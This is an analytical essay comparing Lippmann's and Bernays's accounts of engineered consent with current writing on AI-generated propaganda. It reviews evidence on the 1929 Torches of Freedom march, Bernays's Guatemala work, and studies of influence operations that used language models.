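# Lippmann, Bernays and engineered consent as a baseline for AI persuasion

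## How Lippmann and Bernays thought consent was made

Walter Lippmann (1889–1974) was an American journalist and political thinker who helped found *The New Republic* and advised presidents. Edward Bernays (1891–1995), a nephew of Sigmund Freud, helped found public relations, the business of managing how the public regards a company, a cause or a government. In the 1920s both men wrote about how millions of people come to agree on matters they know only at second hand. Lippmann considered this a problem for democracy, while Bernays sold clients his help in producing such agreement. In one of his best-known stunts, in 1929, women smoked cigarettes in public, and the event made the front page of the *New York Times*.

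Writers on artificial intelligence now use Lippmann and Bernays as a baseline for machine-made persuasion. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online manipulation, is the most prominent, and the title of her book *Invisible Rulers* (2024) echoes a phrase of Bernays's. The comparison depends on what the two men thought propaganda was and how they thought it worked. Propaganda here means information, true or false, that someone spreads to serve their own aims.

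### Two kinds of war work

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government set up a Committee on Public Information under the journalist George Creel to build public support for the war. Bernays worked for the committee and later went to the Paris peace conference in Creel's entourage. According to *Semantic Tyranny* (Jansen, 2013), Lippmann served as a captain in the army's Military Intelligence Branch, which was independent of Creel. In France he wrote leaflets urging German and Austrian soldiers to surrender, and he interviewed prisoners to find out whether Allied propaganda was having any effect. Some histories also list him as a member of Creel's committee, but Jansen calls the evidence for that murky, and Creel objected to the army branch working outside his control.

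Both men later wrote about the wartime campaign at home, and they took different lessons from it. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann went through Creel's own accounts: more than six thousand press releases, 1,438 designs for posters and other display material, and seventy-five thousand volunteer speakers who gave at least 755,190 short speeches to a combined audience of over three hundred million. The country had about a hundred million inhabitants, so that total must count many listeners several times. Lippmann believed the effort had very largely worked, but he was struck by how much labour and money it took to reach everybody, even in a crisis. He wrote that nothing like it existed in peacetime, and that whole sections of the population heard only vaguely about public affairs.

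In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) wrote of the wartime campaign's "astounding success". He credited its method of recruiting the key people in every group, who brought their followers with them, and he thought it natural to ask whether the same method would work for the problems of peace. Neither man had a measure of how many minds the campaign had changed, and Creel's figures cover only the material it sent out.

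### Lippmann: from distant events to consent

Lippmann opened his book with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. It had no telegraph cable, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. In mid-September the islanders went to the quay to hear the verdict in a French murder trial. They learned instead that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, during which they had gone on behaving as friends. Lippmann thought everyone else had been in the same position, only for a shorter time. In late July people all over the world were still making goods they would not be able to ship, because they too were acting on an outdated picture of events.

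Lippmann used the term pseudo-environment for the simplified picture of the world that stands between a person and the real one. People respond to the picture, but their actions have effects in the real world, and the mismatch eventually causes harm. A pseudo-environment can be honest, and Lippmann counted a scientist's deliberate simplifications as an example. He thought nobody could do without such pictures, because the real environment is too big and too fleeting to know directly.

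Lippmann's account of the French general staff at Verdun in February 1916 relied on the memoirs of Jean de Pierrefeu, the officer who edited the army's daily communiqués. On the evening of the 23rd, with the battle going badly for the French, the government asked headquarters to stress the scale of the assault so that a defeat would not come as a shock. The officers found Pierrefeu's draft too mild and a general's rival draft too alarming. A third general chose the simpler text and inserted the words "as had been anticipated". The staff had not been fully prepared, because supporting trenches had not been dug and barbed wire was lacking.

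A few days later the Germans announced that they had stormed Fort Douaumont. French headquarters had no idea what had happened, so it made up a battle with heavy German losses. In fact, confused orders had left the fort almost empty, and some German soldiers had found the door open. French newspapers then inflated the invented account until they had the Germans inside surrounded, and the army had to ask them to drop the story. The men who wrote the first communiqué had known the facts and arranged them, but this time headquarters didn't know the facts. The staff also believed in the war of attrition, which its communiqués promoted with ever-growing figures for German dead. This suggests that the people arranging the facts could come to believe their own account.

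Lippmann concluded from these cases that propaganda in the strict sense needs a barrier between the public and the event. People who can look for themselves may still misunderstand what they see, but nobody else can decide *how* they will misunderstand it. An army already has such a barrier. In peacetime, secrecy and privacy keep some events from the public, and newspapers do much of the remaining selection of what people learn.

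Editors' choices are also limited, because reporters cannot watch everything. Reporters wait at police stations, courts and public offices for an overt act, such as a bankruptcy filing, an arrest or a walkout. Bad conditions in a steel mill become news only when somebody strikes over them, and the coverage may then focus on the strike and barely mention the conditions. The press agent takes advantage of this by giving reporters a situation already shaped into a story. When he wants free coverage, he has, in Lippmann's words, "to start something", meaning a stunt that ties his client to an event the papers are already following. *Public Opinion* thus describes the staged event, the device most associated with Bernays, and uses the suffragists as its example. Lippmann thought press agents saved reporters a good deal of trouble, but he also called the press agent a "censor and propagandist",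 responsible only to his employers.

Readers then interpret what gets through using their stereotypes. Lippmann gave the word its modern sense of a ready-made mental picture that determines what a person notices and how they interpret it. "We define first and then see," he wrote. His evidence was an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where a clown burst into the hall, chased by an armed man. In a rehearsed scene lasting about twenty seconds, the two fought, a shot went off and both ran out. Of the forty observers who wrote reports, only one got less than a fifth of the principal facts wrong, thirteen got more than half wrong, and thirty-four invented at least a tenth of their details. Lippmann concluded that they had seen their stereotype of a brawl. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it showed that witnesses make mistakes but didn't record what each of them had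 expected to see.

Lippmann thought symbols could bring people who hold different pictures of the world into agreement, because feelings can move from one object to another. Suppose one man dislikes the League of Nations, a second hates President Wilson and a third fears organised labour. Asking them to settle a programme would divide them, but a politician can unite them behind "Americanism" because each reads his own grievance into it. Emptier phrases can unite more people, and whoever controls the phrase can choose the concrete policy. Prudent leaders then consult their subordinates enough to make them feel "that they have freely willed the result".

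Lippmann's argument leads to the passage that made the book famous. It would be hard to deny, he wrote, that "the manufacture of consent is capable of great refinements". The art was old, but psychological research and modern communications had improved it, and within a generation "persuasion has become a self-conscious art and a regular organ of popular government". He inferred that democrats could no longer assume that the knowledge needed to govern arises spontaneously in ordinary people.

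Lippmann's remedy was to give each of the ten federal departments an "intelligence bureau", a staff of researchers with life tenure, protected funds and a legal right to examine all papers and question any official. They would report facts but take no part in decisions, because an expert who cares about the outcome "begins to see what he wishes to see". His model was the publication of infant mortality figures, which was often followed by a fall in infant deaths because officials now had those babies in their picture of the city. The reports were meant mainly for officials and the parties to a dispute. Ordinary citizens would judge whether the procedure had been fair and the results were good. Lippmann admitted that the experts would be tempted to become censors, and his only institutional safeguard was to keep investigators and executives strictly apart.

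### Bernays: the procedure

Bernays started from the same overload of facts as Lippmann. Nobody has time to study every issue or compare every soap, as citizens and shoppers do in theory, so people let others narrow their choices. Bernays called those who do the narrowing "an invisible government which is the true ruling power of our country". Lippmann might have accepted much of this description, but Bernays also explained how to hire such people.

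Bernays thought that people carry opinions from one group to another. A man in the Rotary Club, for example, also belongs to a church, a party and a golf club. Each group has leaders whom the others follow, so a propagandist can move a large public by finding and persuading a fairly small number of leaders. An old-fashioned bacon seller would print "Eat more bacon" over and over. Bernays's modern seller works out that physicians influence what people eat, and suggests that they say publicly that bacon is wholesome.

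Before seeking any publicity, the consultant studies the client. He may tell an unpopular orphanage, for example, to reorganise itself before it asks for money. He then studies the public, its groups and their leaders, and after that he settles the client's general policies. He goes to the press only once this is done, if he needs to at all.

Bernays's fullest illustration is the sale of pianos. A direct appeal ("buy a Mozart piano now") has to compete with every other piano maker, and with radios and motor cars as well. People buy cars, he argued, largely because buying cars is the custom of their group, so the thing to change is the custom:

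1. The propagandist picks an idea that would make a piano the natural purchase, here the music room as part of a proper home.
2. He organises an exhibition of period music rooms by well-known decorators and fills them with rare tapestries.
3. He stages a ceremony there and invites people whose tastes others copy, such as a famous violinist, a popular artist and a society leader. The press reports it.
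4. Meanwhile he persuades influential architects to draw music rooms into their plans, with a niche for the piano. Lesser architects imitate them.
5. A householder who now has a music room, or a musical corner of the parlour, thinks of buying a piano. "It will come to him as his own idea."

The client pays for the last step. Nobody has argued with the householder, so he has nothing to resist. But the piano example is hypothetical, and Bernays was inconsistent about how reliable the method was. He called it a "mathematical certainty" that many people would follow their doctors' advice on bacon, yet in the same chapter he wrote that propaganda could never be an exact science and must always allow for a wide margin of error.

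Bernays proposed an ethical code under which the consultant refuses dishonest clients and fraudulent products, and labels his material so that editors know where it comes from. But readers don't see that label. Bernays counted eight important stories on one front page of the *New York Times*, judged four of them to be propaganda, and remarked that the casual reader took them for spontaneous events.

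Bernays defended all this by arguing that a free society could not run without it. He conceded that it might be better to have committees of wise men choose our rulers and our clothes, but said that Americans had chosen open competition, which needed organising. In *Manipulating Public Opinion*, an article for sociologists published the same year, Bernays (1928) added that the manipulator teaches the public how to ask for what it wants, and so protects it against his own possible aggressiveness. By 1947 he had a new name for the work, "the engineering of consent", which he also used as the title of an essay. It meant planned campaigns to win public support for a client's aim, and he called it, in words that Jansen quotes, "the very essence of the democratic process".

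### Where they part, and the quarrel over Lippmann

The two accounts differ in mechanism as well as attitude. Lippmann's generals worked by keeping people away from the event. Bernays had no such power, so he arranged real events. The exhibition would take place, and the violinist would come. A reader who checked the story would find it accurate but still not know why the event had happened. Lippmann's remedy, better facts, is a weaker defence against this method than against an invented battle at Douaumont, but knowing who had paid for the event would help.

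Lippmann described a weakness in democracy and wanted institutions to reduce it, while Bernays thought it was permanent and offered to use it for clients. He wrote that deploring the machinery for shaping opinion meant asking for a society "such as never was and never will be".

Many later readers nonetheless put the two men on the same side. The media scholar James Carey, writing in 1987, described Lippmann as handing democracy to a class of experts, "a new order of samurai", who would mould the public mind. Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, could not find the samurai phrase anywhere in Lippmann, and objected that Lippmann's experts inform elected officials rather than make policy or instruct the masses. Lippmann also did not divide humanity into the clever and the stupid, since he thought everyone, experts included,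 was an outsider on nearly every question.

Lippmann's text mostly supports Schudson. Lippmann says that, without institutions that report the world properly, common interests "can be managed only by a specialized class". Critics can cite the quoted words against him, but his next sentence calls this class irresponsible because it acts on information the public does not share. He intended the bureaus to change that. It is still fair to call him elitist, as Schudson does. Lippmann left citizens only an occasional say, put too much faith in experts, and seems to have assumed that interests would align once everyone had the facts.

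Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) from a phrase of Lippmann's. The book argues that ownership, advertising and reliance on official sources bias American news towards the interests of the powerful. Herman and Chomsky credited Lippmann with the phrase but, as Jansen notes, did not otherwise engage with his work. Chomsky has elsewhere portrayed him as an enemy of democracy.

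Jansen blames Bernays for much of the confusion. Into old age, Bernays liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he the practice. She calls his first book on public relations, *Crystallizing Public Opinion* (1923), a calculated reversal of Lippmann's argument, and she quotes his memoirs, which say he wanted "public opinion" in the title because Lippmann's book had people talking about it. She presents little archival evidence of a partnership. In 1919 Bernays wrote to Lippmann at least three times for help with a campaign on behalf of Lithuanian nationalists, and Lippmann finally answered that he had no suggestions.

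*Propaganda* contains another sign that Jansen is right. Bernays lists Lippmann among the thinkers who had established that groups have minds distinct from those of their members. Lippmann had written nearly the opposite, that "thought is the function of an organism, and a mass is not an organism". But Jansen overstates her case when she calls Lippmann a vehement enemy of all propaganda. He thought that in an emergency, manipulating the masses through symbols might be the only quick way to get something critical done, and Bernays could have found encouragement in the chapter where he says so without distorting it.

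Jansen traces the survival of Bernays's version to the historian Stuart Ewen, who interviewed Bernays, then in his late nineties, and devoted a chapter of *PR! A Social History of Spin* (1996) to Lippmann's supposed influence on him. Ewen's account then convinced Bernays's biographer Larry Tye and the maker of a widely seen BBC documentary, *The Century of the Self*. Ewen admitted in the book that he had underestimated Bernays, and that his entire visit "had been orchestrated by a virtuoso".

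## What Bernays's campaigns achieved

### The march on Fifth Avenue

Bernays owes much of his fame to the women who smoked in New York's 1929 Easter parade, an event now known as the Torches of Freedom march. His client was the American Tobacco Company, the maker of Lucky Strike. According to the American Historical Association, women could by then respectably smoke at home and in places such as hotel lobbies, but smoking in the street was still taboo. The company's president, George Washington Hill, thought that women spent half their time outdoors, and that if they smoked there too the company would "damn near double our female market". Bernays is the source for that remark and for most of what is known about the events before the march.

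Bernays asked A. A. Brill, a psychoanalyst who had studied with Freud, why women wanted to smoke. Brill told him that more women were now doing the same work as men and having fewer children. He said cigarettes, "which are equated with men, become torches of freedom". Bernays then had his secretary, Bertha Hunt, pose as an independent campaigner for women's rights and told her not to mention American Tobacco. She signed a telegram to thirty debutantes proposing "to fight another sex taboo" by smoking on Fifth Avenue on Easter Sunday (quoted in Mostegel, 2019, *Edward Bernays*).

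The United Press, a wire service, announced the plan in advance. On 31 March about ten young women walked up and down the avenue smoking, though newspaper counts ranged from six to twelve. Hunt told a reporter from the *New York World* that she had got the idea when a man asked her in the street to put out her cigarette because it embarrassed him. One of the marchers, Nancy Hardin, smoked alongside her husband, and papers from Georgia to Montana printed a photograph of the couple.

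In his memoir, *Biography of an Idea* (1965), Bernays wrote that the march "caused a national stir" and that front-page stories reported it in words and pictures. He said it taught him that a dramatic appeal, spread by the media, could break down age-old customs. In *The Father of Spin* (1998), Tye went further, writing that "nearly every newspaper in America" covered the event. But American Heritage magazine has named it the most overrated public relations campaign in American history.

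### What the newspapers printed

In 2015 Vanessa Murphree of the University of Southern Mississippi published a study that checked the story against newspapers of the time. She read the clippings about the march that Bernays had kept in scrapbooks, now in the Library of Congress, along with his notes and letters. She also found thirty-five stories in newspaper databases. In *Teaching the Article*, a guide for students, Murphree says she examined more than 250 articles in total and explains that the scrapbooks mostly hold the same wire stories reprinted in different towns.

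She found that the coverage was wide, but much thinner and less admiring than Bernays had claimed. Many editors ran the march as a short item in columns with titles like "Flashes of Life". Reporters at the parade were often more interested in hemlines, because New York women were ignoring the new Paris fashion for longer skirts. The *World* headed its story "Paraders Ignore 10 Girl Smokers". The *New York Times* mentioned the smokers on its front page, but gave them one paragraph of a two-page article (Topić, 2021, *An Analysis of the Smoking Debate ahead of Bernays' 'Torches of Freedom'*). Two of the women told the *Times* which brand they favoured, but the paper didn't print the name.

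Some editors saw through the stunt. A Delaware paper ran the headline "Women Smokers 'Planted'", and a Seattle paper wrote of "Eager Advertisers". But Mostegel notes that no paper named Bernays or American Tobacco, so Bernays hid the client even from people who suspected there was one.

Tye cited three newspapers to support his claim that "nearly every newspaper" carried the story of the march: the *New York Evening World*, the *Shreveport Times* and the *New Mexico State Tribune*. Most of his other evidence came from Bernays's files, memoir and oral history. Murphree thinks historians in general have relied on Bernays as their only source for the march. Her own collection also has gaps. Bernays, as a publicist, had no reason to leave flattering articles out of his scrapbook, but he noted that the clipping services had probably missed many articles. Much of the press of 1929 is also not online,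 so nobody knows how many papers carried the story.

There is also evidence that people noticed the march. The scrapbooks contain thirty-eight editorial responses, and the *Evening Graphic*, a New York tabloid, called the smokers the sensation of the avenue. On 15 April the *Boston Globe* reported that smoking on the street was a growing fad among the city's smart women. In *Recruiting Women Smokers*, Brandt (1996) calls the march a stunt "of genuine historical significance" that set off a national debate. He mentions similar reports from towns across the country, but he takes much of his account of the march from Bernays.

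The *Globe* story is the best sign of a change in behaviour, since it is about smoking in the street and appeared two weeks after the parade. But it covers only one fashionable set in one city. News of the parade also gave editors a reason to look for street smokers, some of whom may have smoked there before it.

### Women's smoking before and after 1929

The cigarette was a symbol of women's freedom before Bernays promoted it as one. Brandt quotes an *Atlantic Monthly* writer who in 1916 called it "the symbol of emancipation, the temporary substitute for the ballot". In *Advertising, the Uneasy Persuasion* (1984), Schudson wrote that women smoking in public had been "making the front page for years" without Bernays's help.

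Topić studied 294 *New York Times* articles on smoking from 1870 to 1929, 113 of them from the 1920s. In 1921 Congress was considering a bill to fine women who smoked in public in Washington. In 1922 the paper reported that a policeman had allegedly knocked a cigarette out of a nineteen-year-old woman's hand on Eighth Avenue, and in 1925 a survey at Vassar, a women's college, found 433 students who liked to smoke and 524 who did not smoke. Topić concludes that Bernays joined a real campaign for equality and gave women a voice in it. The articles show that the dispute was real and old. It is more doubtful that he gave women a voice, because he scripted the event for them and concealed who was paying.

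Cigarette makers had noticed women smokers well before 1929. Bonner (1926), in *Why Cigarette Makers Don't Advertise to Women*, reported that women already smoked about 15 per cent of the country's cigarettes and had taken up smoking of their own accord. The companies were afraid to advertise directly to them in case the reformers who had brought in Prohibition turned on tobacco next. An unnamed industry leader told Bonner that the companies were ready to do so, "but not just now".

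Time's *Billions in Smoke* says Marlboro ran the first cigarette campaign openly aimed at women in 1927, and puts the 1928 advertising budgets of the three leading manufacturers at $60–70 million. In 1928 Lucky Strike began telling women to "Reach for a Lucky Instead of a Sweet". Bernays worked on that campaign, sending editors photographs of slender Paris models and medical warnings about sugar.

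To show that the march mattered, one would want to know how many women smoked before and after it. The usual figures come from very different places, and some measure women's share of all cigarettes while others measure the share of women who smoked:

| Year | Estimate | Share of | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 or 1924 | 5% | cigarettes | A 1932 work by Wills and Wills |
| 1926 | 15% | cigarettes | Bonner, who gives no source |
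| 1929 | 12% | cigarettes | Moody's, an investment research firm |
| 1931 | at least 14% | cigarettes | *Printers' Ink*, a trade magazine |
| 1929 | 16% | women | Calculated from the 12% above |
| 1930 | 2% | women | Reconstructed from a 1955 survey |
| 1935 | 18% | women | *Fortune* magazine's national survey |

Most of these appear in Ernster (1985), in *Mixed messages for women*, or in *Patterns of Tobacco Use Among Women and Girls*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 2001 report on women and smoking. The chapter describes all data on women's smoking from before 1935 as anecdotal. Tax records gave a good count of cigarettes sold but didn't include who smoked them, so every split between men and women was an estimate.

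People most often quote the 12 per cent figure for 1929. *Time* reported it from a Moody's study of the tobacco industry, which put women's consumption at fourteen billion cigarettes. Ernster repeats another Moody's figure, that women who smoked averaged 2.4 cigarettes a day. At that rate, fourteen billion cigarettes a year would require about sixteen million women smokers, or roughly two in five adult women in the country. Six years later, *Fortune* found that fewer than one in five smoked. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

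Later writers have added errors. A Stanford University page on tobacco advertising misreports women's share of cigarettes as the share of women who smoked, stating that "only 5 percent of American women smoked in 1923". Tye uses the 12 per cent to show how much work Bernays still had to do when he began promoting slimness, but that figure is for 1929. The slimming advertisements had started in 1928, and nine months of 1929 came after the march.

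If Bonner is left out, the estimates taken at face value show women's share rising by about seven percentage points in the five or six years up to 1929 and by about two points in the next two years, which is steady growth with no visible jump at the march. If Bonner is included, they show women's share falling between 1926 and 1929, which hardly anyone believes. I would not rely on either version of the trend.

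Later surveys that asked people when they had started smoking are more useful. They show a sharp rise in smoking among white women born between 1910 and 1914, who were in their teens at the time of the march. The march could explain this rise, but advertising and the example of older students could explain it equally well. The same surveys show a similar rise, without a march, among men born a decade earlier. Among black women, the large increase came with those born in 1920–24. This looks like a habit spreading from one group to the next over decades.

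Ernster cites a survey of 500 people in four cities, published in 1937, eight years after the march. Of the women interviewed, 81 per cent still disapproved of women smoking in public, the taboo Bernays said he had helped to break.

Higher cigarette sales after the march are weak evidence that it worked. The usual argument, as given by The Society Pages, a sociology website, is that people considered the march a success because sales to women increased afterwards. According to estimates in Time's *Smoky Year*, Lucky Strike's sales rose from 36.4 billion cigarettes in 1929 to 42.6 billion in 1930, while Camel's and Chesterfield's fell. In 1934 Bernays spent six months making green the fashionable colour, because Hill feared that women disliked the green Lucky Strike packet, yet the brand's sales fell by 4.5 billion cigarettes that year. By the usual argument's reasoning, Bernays would be to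 blame for the fall, but the statisticians who compiled the figures attributed it to rivals' advertising. That seems reasonable, and the same caution should apply to crediting him with the 1930 rise.

The evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the campaign. Somebody could have investigated this in 1929 by counting women smoking in the streets of several cities before and after Easter, and comparing cities where the papers had played up the march with cities where they had ignored it, but nobody did. The march probably drew some attention to street smoking and may have encouraged some women to try it, but there is no good evidence that it changed how many women smoked.

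### United Fruit and Guatemala

In the early 1950s Bernays tried to persuade a much smaller audience, American editors and officials, that communists were gaining control of Guatemala. He worked for the United Fruit Company, an American banana firm that was the country's largest landowner. In 1952 the government of Jacobo Árbenz passed a land reform that took uncultivated land from big estates. Bernays sent editors and officials information, partly through a front organisation called the Middle America Information Bureau, and took publishers and editors on tours of the region at the company's expense. In June 1954 a small force of exiles, organised and armed by the CIA, brought Árbenz down.

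If Bernays did help to cause the coup against Árbenz, he needed to convince only a few dozen people, and no survey of public opinion would have detected his influence. But those people had other reasons to act. President Truman's administration had already approved a covert plan against Árbenz in 1952 and then dropped it. President Eisenhower's administration had its own fear of communism, and United Fruit had its own connections in Washington. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), argued that the company and its publicity played a large part in the coup. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argued that anti-communism explains the decision even without the company's influence.

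The press was also easy to convince. Thomas McCann, who worked in United Fruit's publicity department, later wrote that it was hard to say journalists had been manipulated when they had been so eager for it. Bernays may have made the coverage more hostile and the coup easier to defend at home, but because of the CIA operation, no one can judge his influence from the outcome.

### Measuring the audience

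In both cases Bernays was in a bad position to know what he had achieved. He could see what he sent out and what the papers printed, much as Creel could count his posters, but not what readers did next, let alone what they would have done without the campaign. He also sold campaigns for a living, so he had a commercial reason to retell his successes but not his failures. According to Mostegel, he had plenty of setbacks but never used the word "failure".

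His account of his own trade had similar problems. *Reconsidering propaganda in U.S. public relations history* (Myers, 2015) found that "propaganda" had mostly negative connotations in the American press from 1810 to 1918, although Bernays had said the word was neutral during that period. His critics had little incentive to correct his boasts about his power, since a warning about manipulation is more urgent if the manipulation works. When they repeated his stories, several sources seemed to agree, but they were all relying on his testimony.

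Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian-born sociologist at Columbia University, studied the audience instead. In 1940, during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, he and his colleagues interviewed the same 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. They interviewed other groups less often to check that the repeated questioning was not changing people's answers. Because they had each person's earlier replies, they could see who had changed their mind.

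In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet reported that between May and October the campaign reinforced the existing choice of 53 per cent of their panel. Another 14 per cent started out undecided and settled on the party their background would have predicted. Only 8 per cent switched sides. Even that figure doesn't cleanly measure persuasion, because everyone in the county lived through the campaign and some of the 8 per cent might have switched without it.

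The interviewers also noticed that people mentioned political conversations more often than anything on the radio or in print. People who gave advice followed the news more closely than those who took it. Lazarsfeld's team suggested that the media reach many people through better-informed acquaintances, an idea now known as the two-step flow. They had not designed the study to test this idea, so they needed another one.

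For that study, researchers interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, in 1945, and Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in *Personal Influence* (1955). The women described recent changes in their shopping, fashion, film choices and opinions on public affairs, and said who or what had influenced them. The interviewers then tried to find the people the women had named. In shopping, fashion and films, personal contacts generally seemed to matter more than the media. The influential women came from every level of society but differed by subject, with mothers of large families prominent in household shopping and young single women in fashion.

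Bernays was therefore right to argue in *Propaganda* that people take their opinions from others in their groups, but he had sought out debutantes and society leaders, while the women of Decatur more often followed a relative or a neighbour. The method still depended on people knowing what had influenced them, and a friend's advice is easier to remember than an advertisement. Neither study had a comparison group that the messages had not reached. Later experiments on persuasion added one.

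## How the comparison with AI is argued

Bernays could have been right about how opinions spread even if his own campaigns achieved little. DiResta's comparison relies mainly on his account of the method, and she believes social media has made that method available to almost anyone. In her view, AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but somebody still has to find it an audience.

### From hidden persuaders to influencers

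DiResta came to the subject while campaigning in 2015 for a California bill to get more schoolchildren vaccinated. In Molloy's interview *The machinery of modern propaganda*, she recalled that Facebook's advertising tool suggested anti-vaccine keywords to her campaign, while the site recommended anti-vaccine groups to its users. She later studied online manipulation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which wound down in 2024 under legal and political pressure. She now works at Georgetown University.

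Her argument starts from group identity. In *Understanding the People Who Turn Lies Into Reality*, Hendrix (2024) asked her why Bernays mattered to her book. She said he had realised that he could sell things to people by addressing them as members of a group. A cigarette company could create demand by making it seem that the people you admire want cigarettes too. Bernays's invisible rulers were the unseen people behind the politician or the product who chose the words.

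DiResta had already explained how others gained these means in *Computational Propaganda*, a 2018 essay for The Yale Review. The early web let people publish for free and without editors, but readers had trouble finding any particular blog. Social networks then gathered the audience on a few sites and sold cheap, precise advertising to anyone who wanted to reach part of it. Share buttons let messages spread for free. Since nobody could read everything, the companies used algorithms to pick what each person saw, and propagandists learned to exploit those algorithms.

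A search engine can only return what somebody has written. DiResta found that a search for "vitamin K shot", a routine injection for newborns, brought up almost entirely anti-vaccine material, because doctors had written so little about it. Researchers call such a gap a data void. A group of automated accounts could push a phrase onto a list of trending topics, and reporters who saw it there might write about it. Recommendation systems offered people whatever similar users had liked, so someone who believed one conspiracy theory soon heard about others.

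In 2018 DiResta applied Bernays's term "invisible rulers" to "the people who control the algorithms" and to the strategists best at gaming them. Her 2024 book, *Invisible Rulers*, adds influencers, people with large personal followings online, and focuses on how influencers, algorithms and crowds work together. An algorithm shows someone a post because it is likely to hold their attention. The person reposts it or adds a comment, which friends who trust them see. The person also becomes more attached to the side they have taken in public. DiResta summarizes the process as "if you make it trend, you make it true".

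DiResta calls the result a bespoke reality, a version of events fitted to one group. Herman and Chomsky had described media companies that promoted a national identity because they wanted a national audience, but an influencer can make a living from a niche audience. DiResta's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when people at home with their phones came to trust entirely different sets of experts depending on whom they followed. "People are operating in complete parallel universes," she says in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Society Needs to Adapt to a World of Widespread Disinformation*. That is an exaggeration, and Lippmann had already noticed that people who share a world can think and feel in different ones. The newer part is that the pictures are now adjusted to each group's reactions, and members of the group help to make them.

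### Bernays as the starting point

DiResta got some of the history wrong in the Hendrix interview. She dated "the manufacture of consent" to the early 1930s, about ten years late, and said that Bernays worked with Lippmann on selling the war to Americans, although Lippmann's leaflets were for enemy soldiers. These were slips in conversation and don't undermine the argument.

The cigarette example matters more. Bernays certainly appealed to group identity in the Fifth Avenue march, which supports DiResta's claim that he used this method. But there is no good evidence that the march made more women smoke, so its power can't be measured against an influencer's or a chatbot's.

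Influencers also fit awkwardly into the role of invisible ruler. In Bernays's plan for selling pianos, the closest thing to an influencer is the famous violinist at the exhibition, whom everyone can see, while the invisible ruler is the publicist who invited him. DiResta comes close to saying this when she notes that brands were the first to see what influencers could do for them, recognizing, for instance, that a young mother might be the perfect face for a detergent. An influencer with a secret sponsor fits Bernays's scheme well, but one who shares their own opinions with a large following is an ordinary group leader.

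In a 2025 interview on *Conversations with Bill Kristol*, Renée DiResta said that with earlier media "the audience was passive", and she called participation the biggest change. The research behind the two-step flow contradicts the first claim if she meant it literally, since the women of Decatur were advising each other in 1945. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that much of this talk has moved from kitchens and shops to platforms where a company can rank it and a propagandist can fake it.

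A critic on the left could object that centring a book on influencers can make governments and large companies look like just a few more voices, when they have far more money to spend on being heard. DiResta agrees that the incentives Herman and Chomsky described still operate, and says she wanted to update their model. Some of her later research supports the objection.

### Cheap content and scarce attention

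DiResta has been writing about AI-made propaganda since before ChatGPT was widely used. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report she co-wrote with researchers from Georgetown and OpenAI, set out what language models might do for covert campaigns. They sorted the changes by who runs a campaign, how they behave and what they publish:

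- **Actors:** lower costs would attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda as a service.
- **Behaviour:** campaigns would grow, testing messages would become cheaper, and chatbots could argue with people one at a time.
- **Content:** foreign propagandists would make fewer mistakes of language and culture. Their accounts would also be harder to catch, because they would no longer paste the same text everywhere.

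Some of this had already happened on a small scale. A Harvard medical student had used GPT-2, an early language model, to write comments on a change to Idaho's public health insurance, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Researchers also sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. Machine text passed for human in both cases, but neither study measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

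Goldstein and colleagues also listed what a propagandist needs: a model has to exist, the propagandist has to have access to it, the text has to reach people, and it has to affect what they believe. A better model may write more persuasively, but the propagandist must still get the text seen.

OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models, in 2024, suggested that many campaigns using them could not reach an audience. In *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), an op-ed for MIT Technology Review, Goldstein and DiResta wrote that some of the output looked like spam and that audiences had not responded to it. Campaigns that were not promoted by an algorithm or an influencer often had no audience. A Russia-linked group later used ChatGPT to invent a research institute, with papers, an index and real experts who had never agreed to take part. Its posts also reached few people, according to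 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

Propagandists struggled to engage audiences before they had language models. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, revisited six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes. People can read a tweet without liking it, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody saw them, but writing the tweets more cheaply would not have fixed the lack of response. DiResta's remark that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" applies equally well to Creel's posters and Bernays's scrapbooks.

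People did watch the AI propaganda produced during the 2026 war with Iran. DiResta's (2026) essay for *Time*, *When Virality Is The Message*, described LEGO animations of President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, some with catchy rap soundtracks. A group called Explosive News claimed to have made most of the popular ones and said it was independent of the Iranian government. The White House also posted clips that cut between real air strikes and video games, and its press secretary boasted of more than two billion impressions. DiResta argued that people share such videos because they are funny or strange, whether or not they agree with them. She thinks persuasion is too narrow a test, because the videos also affect what people notice about the war and who seems to be winning.

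AI's part in this success is hard to isolate. DiResta's own essay mentions a LEGO-style video about the pandemic that Chinese state media released in April 2020, before these tools existed, and that drew millions of views. A source quoted in Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026) thought the new videos were no different from old propaganda posters. AI let more people make polished cartoons quickly, but much of their spread was due to the joke and the familiar toys.

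DiResta's wider claim, about what people notice, is also harder to check than a claim about changed votes. The two billion impressions measure how often the videos appeared on screens, not what viewers took from them. Researchers at Clemson University tried a better measure, tracking false stories about President Zelensky of Ukraine from a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches, as Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. A search at least shows that someone was curious about a story, although people also search for stories they doubt.

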